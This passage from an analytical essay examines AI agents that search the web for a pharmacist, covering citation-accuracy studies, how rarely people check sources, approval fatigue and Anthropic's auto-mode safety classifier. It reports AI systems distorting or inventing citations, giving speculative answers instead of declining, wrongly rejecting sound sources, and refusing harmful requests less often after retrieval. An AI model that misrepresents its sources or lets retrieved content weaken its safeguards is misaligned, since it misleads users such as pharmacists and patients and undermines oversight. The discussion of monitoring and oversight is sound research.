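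The test results can replace the made-up value of *a* in the comparison between a closed list and an open search, with the other values unchanged (*f* = 0.3, *m* = 0.02 and *u* = 0.8). With Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 31.4%, the closed list is better unless a missed finding does at least 5.9 times as much harm as a false one. With GPT-5.4-mini's rate of 0.8%, the threshold is 0.15, so open search is almost always better.

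But the formula treats *u*, the chance that the model finds and properly uses a true finding outside the list, as the same for every model. A model that rejects too much has a lower *u*, and it also does harm that the formula leaves out. If the agent tells the pharmacist that a sound preprint about a drug interaction is fabricated, the pharmacist is worse off than if the agent had never mentioned it, because they now have a reason to stop looking. Anyone testing an agent for adoption should therefore include some pages that are surprising but true.

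### Accuracy and refusals

Retrieval can also change how a model responds to requests it should refuse. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, using five small models, all now well behind the leading ones. They also measured how much searching helped one of the models, Llama 3.2. A judge model scored its answers to web questions at 3.30 out of 5 without web access and 3.59 or 3.68 with it, depending on the agent software. Access to Wikipedia raised its score on questions about Wikipedia articles from 2.15 to 2.95.

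Yu and colleagues also tested four sets of harmful or biased requests, and every model refused less often on all four once it could search the web. On one set, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate dropped from 96% to between 85% and 89%. On another, Gemma's dropped from 88% to about 60%. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance. Reminding the model to consider safety usually reversed part of the drop.

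Similarly, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* that retrieval can increase compliance with harmful requests even when the retrieved pages warn against the behaviour.

Restricting an agent to better sources probably wouldn't solve this problem. On all four sets of requests that Yu and colleagues tested, models that could search only Wikipedia also refused less often than models without search.

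## Whether people check what they are shown or asked to approve

If an agent adopts the blog's claim that the two drugs are safe together, the pharmacist can still catch the error before the patient takes them. The chance that the pharmacist misses it is the last factor in whether a false page misleads a user, and the value used for it so far, 0.8, is made up. People who favour disclosure expect a list of sources to lower that chance. People who favour confirmation rely on the pharmacist to be attentive earlier, when deciding whether the agent may use a source. But readers seldom open the pages that an AI answer cites, and users of at least one widely used agent approve almost all of its requests.

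### Whether the cited pages support the answer

Following a citation exposes an error only if the page contradicts the claim, doesn't contain it, or is obviously a poor source. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes an early citation test from March 2025. Researchers at the Tow Center took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results, but AI tools that couldn't answer correctly tended to give wrong or speculative answers instead of declining. The tools also invented links and cited copies of articles on other sites. These results are now dated, and identifying an article is a different task from supporting a claim.

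In 2026, two teams measured how often the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews support the overviews' claims, and got very different results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April and collected 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into single claims and compare each claim with the pages the overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of 98,020 claims.

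The 11% is the share of claims that were unsupported, though Popular Science reported it as a share of "results". An average overview contains about 13 claims, and about 58% of overviews had at least one that was unsupported. If the unsupported claims were scattered at random, about 78% of overviews would have at least one, so they must cluster in some overviews. A reader who finds one therefore has reason to suspect the rest of the answer.

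Most of the unsupported claims appeared on none of the cited pages. For 2.7% of all claims, a cited page contradicted the overview. Xu and colleagues remark that someone who sees only the overview "has no way to detect" this. *Popular Science* applies the remark to the whole 11%. The true share of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%, because the researchers didn't collect pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim they could have supported, the share would fall to about 5.3%.

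*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for health questions. In September, the researchers gave Google 3,611 questions from a set OpenAI built to test medical answers. An automatic checker found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. Because the checker was stricter than human coders, the corrected estimate is 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45.3% to 68.6%. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

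The gap between the two studies is surprising because health was the best-supported subject in the earlier one, with support for 94.8% of claims. But that figure comes from only 74 overviews, and most of the trending searches were a few words long, whereas the health questions averaged about 44 words. The tests also differed. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it, while Agnoli and colleagues looked at the pages attached to that statement. The stricter test is closer to what a reader does, since few people would search eight pages for support that the attached page lacks. Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because support within the health questions fell only from 52.2% for the simplest to 46.3% for the most complex.

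A page can also contain the claim and still be the wrong page to cite. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, looked for several kinds of failure at once. They put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models that search the web, and evaluated 761,495 citations:

| Failure | Example | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| The answer distorts the page | A claim that the page doesn't contain | 30.6% |
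| The type of source doesn't suit the subject | A personal blog cited on a medical question | 27.1% |
| The page's purpose conflicts with the question | A promotional page cited for a factual question | 5.1% |

Only 0.42% of citations failed in all three ways, but a little over half failed in at least one. Depending on the model, between 71% and 96% of responses contained at least one failing citation. (The paper's abstract describes the upper figure as a share of users, but the data count responses.)

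The middle row needs some caution. Seo and colleagues scored suitability by the type of publication and the subject, so an accurate blog by a clinical pharmacologist would count as unsuitable for a medical question. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, made the individual judgements, though it agreed well with human annotators on the samples they checked. The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the cited addresses. Forums often blocked access, so the real share of unsuitable sources is probably higher.

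Their most useful finding for the pharmacist is that a source list can look reliable even when the answer distorts the pages it cites. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but distorted the page in 42.3%, while Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources for 30.1% and distorted the page in 12.3%. A pharmacist who judged the two answers by the names in the source list would prefer GPT-5's, although its pages were much less likely to support what it wrote. In another case, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, so a reader couldn't have told from the answers alone which were well sourced. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it faithfully, while the models from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs and distorted most or all of them.

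An answer may be wrong even when its citations fully support it. Agnoli and colleagues had a model grade each overview against criteria that physicians had written for the question. The grades for accuracy and completeness were essentially uncorrelated with citation support (0.01), and overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. Where physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made such a claim.

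Checking citations could still be worthwhile despite this result. About 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for missing content, and a citation can't reveal what an answer leaves out. The automatic checker also made mistakes, which would hide any weak relationship. But the result is a reason not to assume that a well-cited answer is correct. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the system may write from its training and then look for pages that match. If so, a pharmacist who follows a citation is reading a page that contributed little to the advice.

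### How often readers look

The best data on ordinary behaviour come from a Pew Research Center study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. Participants clicked a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

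People can also check an overview by opening an ordinary search result, but they clicked on one in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was an overview, after 26% of visits compared with 16%. Overviews tend to appear for different kinds of searches, which could explain some of this, but the differences remained after the researchers accounted for the length and form of the query. Xu and colleagues also cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, so overviews probably caused much of the drop.

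The 1% figure may be slightly too low. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources and collected the overviews in April, by which time some had probably changed. More importantly, most searches don't warrant checking the sources. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes has no reason to open three sources, while a pharmacist with a patient at the counter would surely check more often than the average person. Still, a policy that relies on readers to check sources has to change what most of them do now.

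Citations can also raise trust without anyone reading them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some saw answers without citations, and others saw one citation or five. For nearly half of the people who saw citations, the software showed random links taken from other participants' questions.

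Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, so some people must have noticed that something was wrong. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking meant only holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once.

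People who checked the citations also reported less trust. Ding and colleagues interpret this to mean that people check when they are already suspicious. But in some cases seeing the address may have caused the distrust, especially if the citation was random. Because the experiment measured trust and didn't vary whether the answers were right, it can't show whether citations make people accept more wrong answers, which is what matters for the pharmacist. It does show that a citation can reassure people even when it is unrelated to the answer.

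Experts working in their own field behave differently. For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers think aloud as they used AI tools to explore the literature. Eight rechecked claims by hand, verifying names, years and citations, sometimes more than once. One read each abstract first to make sure the tool wasn't inventing things or taking them out of context. Another had found real but irrelevant references: "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection."

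All 15 also relied on shortcuts such as recognising an author's name. This works for someone who knows the field, but a student can't do it, and it fails if a stranger has put a famous collaboration's name on a preprint, as has happened on arXiv. Ten limited the damage by using AI only for tasks where a mistake would matter little. The study is small, and people probably check more than usual when they know someone is watching. Even while being observed, only about half rechecked claims by hand.

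These figures allow a rough estimate of how much harm a list of citations can prevent. Suppose a reader notices the blog's error whenever they look at the source and never otherwise. With the earlier made-up values of 0.3 for retrieval and 0.4 for adoption, 12% of answers would mislead a reader who never looked. A reader who looked as often as the participants in the citation experiment would be misled by 10.8% of answers, and one who clicked as rarely as the people in Pew's data by 11.9%. Disclosure would then prevent at most about a tenth of the harm. The pharmacist should do better, partly because they may recognise a dangerous dose without opening a source. Disclosure also helps a hospital that later searches its records for a withdrawn preprint, even if nobody read the record at the time.

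### How often people approve what an agent asks

Requests for confirmation may not solve this problem. The agent stops until the user responds, but the user can respond without considering the request. Users could come to confirm by reflex because of habituation, the tendency to react less and less to a recurring signal, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it.

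Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports figures for the company's coding agent, which can ask the user before it runs a command. Users approved 97% of these requests. By itself this isn't evidence of carelessness, since an attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless. To find out whether people would notice a harmful one, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it had no effect.)

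The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like habituation, but testers who click quickly get through more requests, so part of the decline may reflect which testers got that far. Habituation can't explain why the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early on.

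The testers weren't working on their own code, so a mistake wouldn't have hurt them, and people with more at stake might be more careful. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why its agent would now ask less often, with an automated check taking over most of the user's role. Even if the real catch rate were two or three times as high, most dangerous commands would still get through.

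It is unclear whether a pharmacist would do better with sources. Pharmacists are legally and morally responsible for the patient, which the testers were not. But a request to open a page about two drugs looks the same whether the page is right or wrong, while anyone who reads a command that deletes a database can see that it is dangerous.

The earlier formula for the gain from asking shows how much attention matters. With the same made-up values (a 10% chance that the source is wrong, a cost of 100 for relying on a wrong source, a benefit of 5 from a sound one and a cost of 0.5 for the interruption), asking an attentive user gained 7.05. Now suppose that the user refuses 13.6% of wrong sources, as the testers did with dangerous commands, and 3% of sound ones, in line with the overall rejection rate:

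$$G = 0.1 \times 0.136 \times 100 - 0.9 \times 0.03 \times 5 - 0.5 \approx 0.73$$

The gain has fallen by nine-tenths. If the user refuses only 5% of wrong sources, as happens after 50 requests, the result is −0.14, so the interruptions do slightly more harm than they prevent. In this example, asking is worthwhile only if the user refuses more than about 6% of wrong sources.

### What asking costs the pharmacist

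The pharmacist's agent opened 12 pages to answer one question. At that rate, if the pharmacist asks 30 questions a day and the agent requests approval for every page, it will interrupt them 360 times, or once every 80 seconds in an eight-hour shift. They would reach the fiftieth request during the fifth question.

A narrower rule reduces the number quickly. Of the five pages that the answer cites, only the preprint and the blog are unreviewed. The blog contradicts the regulator, so the agent can leave it out without asking anyone. The preprint matters only if the patient is over 75, because the other sources cover younger patients. If every question resembled this one and the pharmacist spent 30 seconds on each request, the cost would be:

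| When the agent asks | Requests per question | Requests per day | Time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening any page | 12 | 360 | 3 hours |
| Before citing any page | 5 | 150 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Before citing any unreviewed page | 2 | 60 | 30 minutes |
| When an unreviewed page would change the answer | 0 or 1 | 0 to 30 | 15 minutes at most |

Few people would spend three hours a day on this. The pharmacist could get through all 360 requests in half an hour by spending five seconds on each, but that is only enough time to read a title and click "yes" without judging the source.

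Asking about everything may also prevent less harm than asking about a few things. Suppose that 10 of the 360 requests concern sources that would change a dose. Each of the 360 has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an error would do 100 units of harm in those 10 cases but only 1 unit in the other 350. If the agent asks only about the 10 and the pharmacist catches 17% of the errors, the requests prevent 17 units of harm on average. If it asks about all 360 and the pharmacist catches 5%, they prevent only 6.75 units, of which 5 come from the 10 important requests. The 350 extra requests also cause interruptions equivalent to 175 units of harm. So an agent deciding whether to ask should consider how the request would affect the user's attention to later ones, as well as whether it would be worth making on its own.

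### Fewer and better requests

The most obvious improvement is to ask for confirmation only when the stakes are high and the source is unreviewed. Anthropic has tested a similar approach for commands. In auto mode, a classifier (a model trained to sort actions into safe and risky) lets safe commands run and blocks risky ones. The agent then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, while the testers blocked 13.6%. In October the company said it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most of its other apps as well.

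The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic's post omits how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment. A filter that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic reports that some customers use auto mode as their standard setting, which suggests that false alarms are tolerable. At one of these customers, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action.

In the same experiment, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, so they were a weak backup for the filter. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible if they review a few changes carefully, but the experiment gives little reason to expect someone who has been approving routine requests all day to catch much.

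This test concerned commands that destroy or leak data, and a similar filter for sources would need different information, including each page's review status. To check whether a source changes the answer, the agent could write the answer with and without it and ask the user only if the two versions differ on something important, such as a dose. This would take extra computation, but it wouldn't depend on the model's opinion of the source, which is a poor guide. It is unclear how well this would work, since a source can influence a draft in ways that a quick comparison misses.

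Reducing the number of requests won't be enough, because the testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session still missed it most of the time. The content of the requests also has to improve. Developers could show the decisive passage in the request, next to the claim that depends on it, as in the pharmacist's second request about the 14 patients. Readers could then check the claim without clicking, which matters if only 1% of visits lead to a click.

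The evidence that people check requests is indirect. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Plans are rarer than commands, and they describe the user's own project in terms the user can assess. But users may reject a reasonable plan because they prefer another approach. The rejection rate therefore shows that people read some requests, but not that they catch errors in them.

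Quoting a passage could even make matters worse. If random links can raise trust, a quotation from the blog might reassure a hurried pharmacist more than the blog's name would warn them. The quotation would correctly show that the blog calls the drugs safe at ordinary doses, but that is irrelevant. The request should therefore show the regulator's conflicting sentence beside it. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Anthropic tested requests of this kind. A direct test would give pharmacists a series of answers, some based on a wrong source, and vary what the request displays. It would need to count both the wrong sources they accept and the sound ones they refuse, since an alarming request could lead them to refuse more of both.

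The pharmacist could also make one choice that covers a whole kind of source, such as "use preprints as background only", which removes most of the interruptions. But users of coding agents tend to make such choices much too broad. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. It reports that 5% had rules that allow any command, and another 43% had rules with practically the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval. These figures don't measure how much harm followed, but they suggest that people who are tired of requests will switch off more of them than they should.

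A pharmacist who clicks "always allow preprints" during a busy hour could make the same mistake, and the permission would still apply months later to a preprint about a lethal dose. Auto mode partly addresses this problem by ignoring any rule broad enough to let commands bypass the classifier. An agent for pharmacists could accept a standing permission to read preprints but still ask before basing a dose on a single preprint. The permission could also expire at the end of the task. It would be better still for the hospital's drug committee to set the standing rule, since its members can discuss it at length without a patient waiting.
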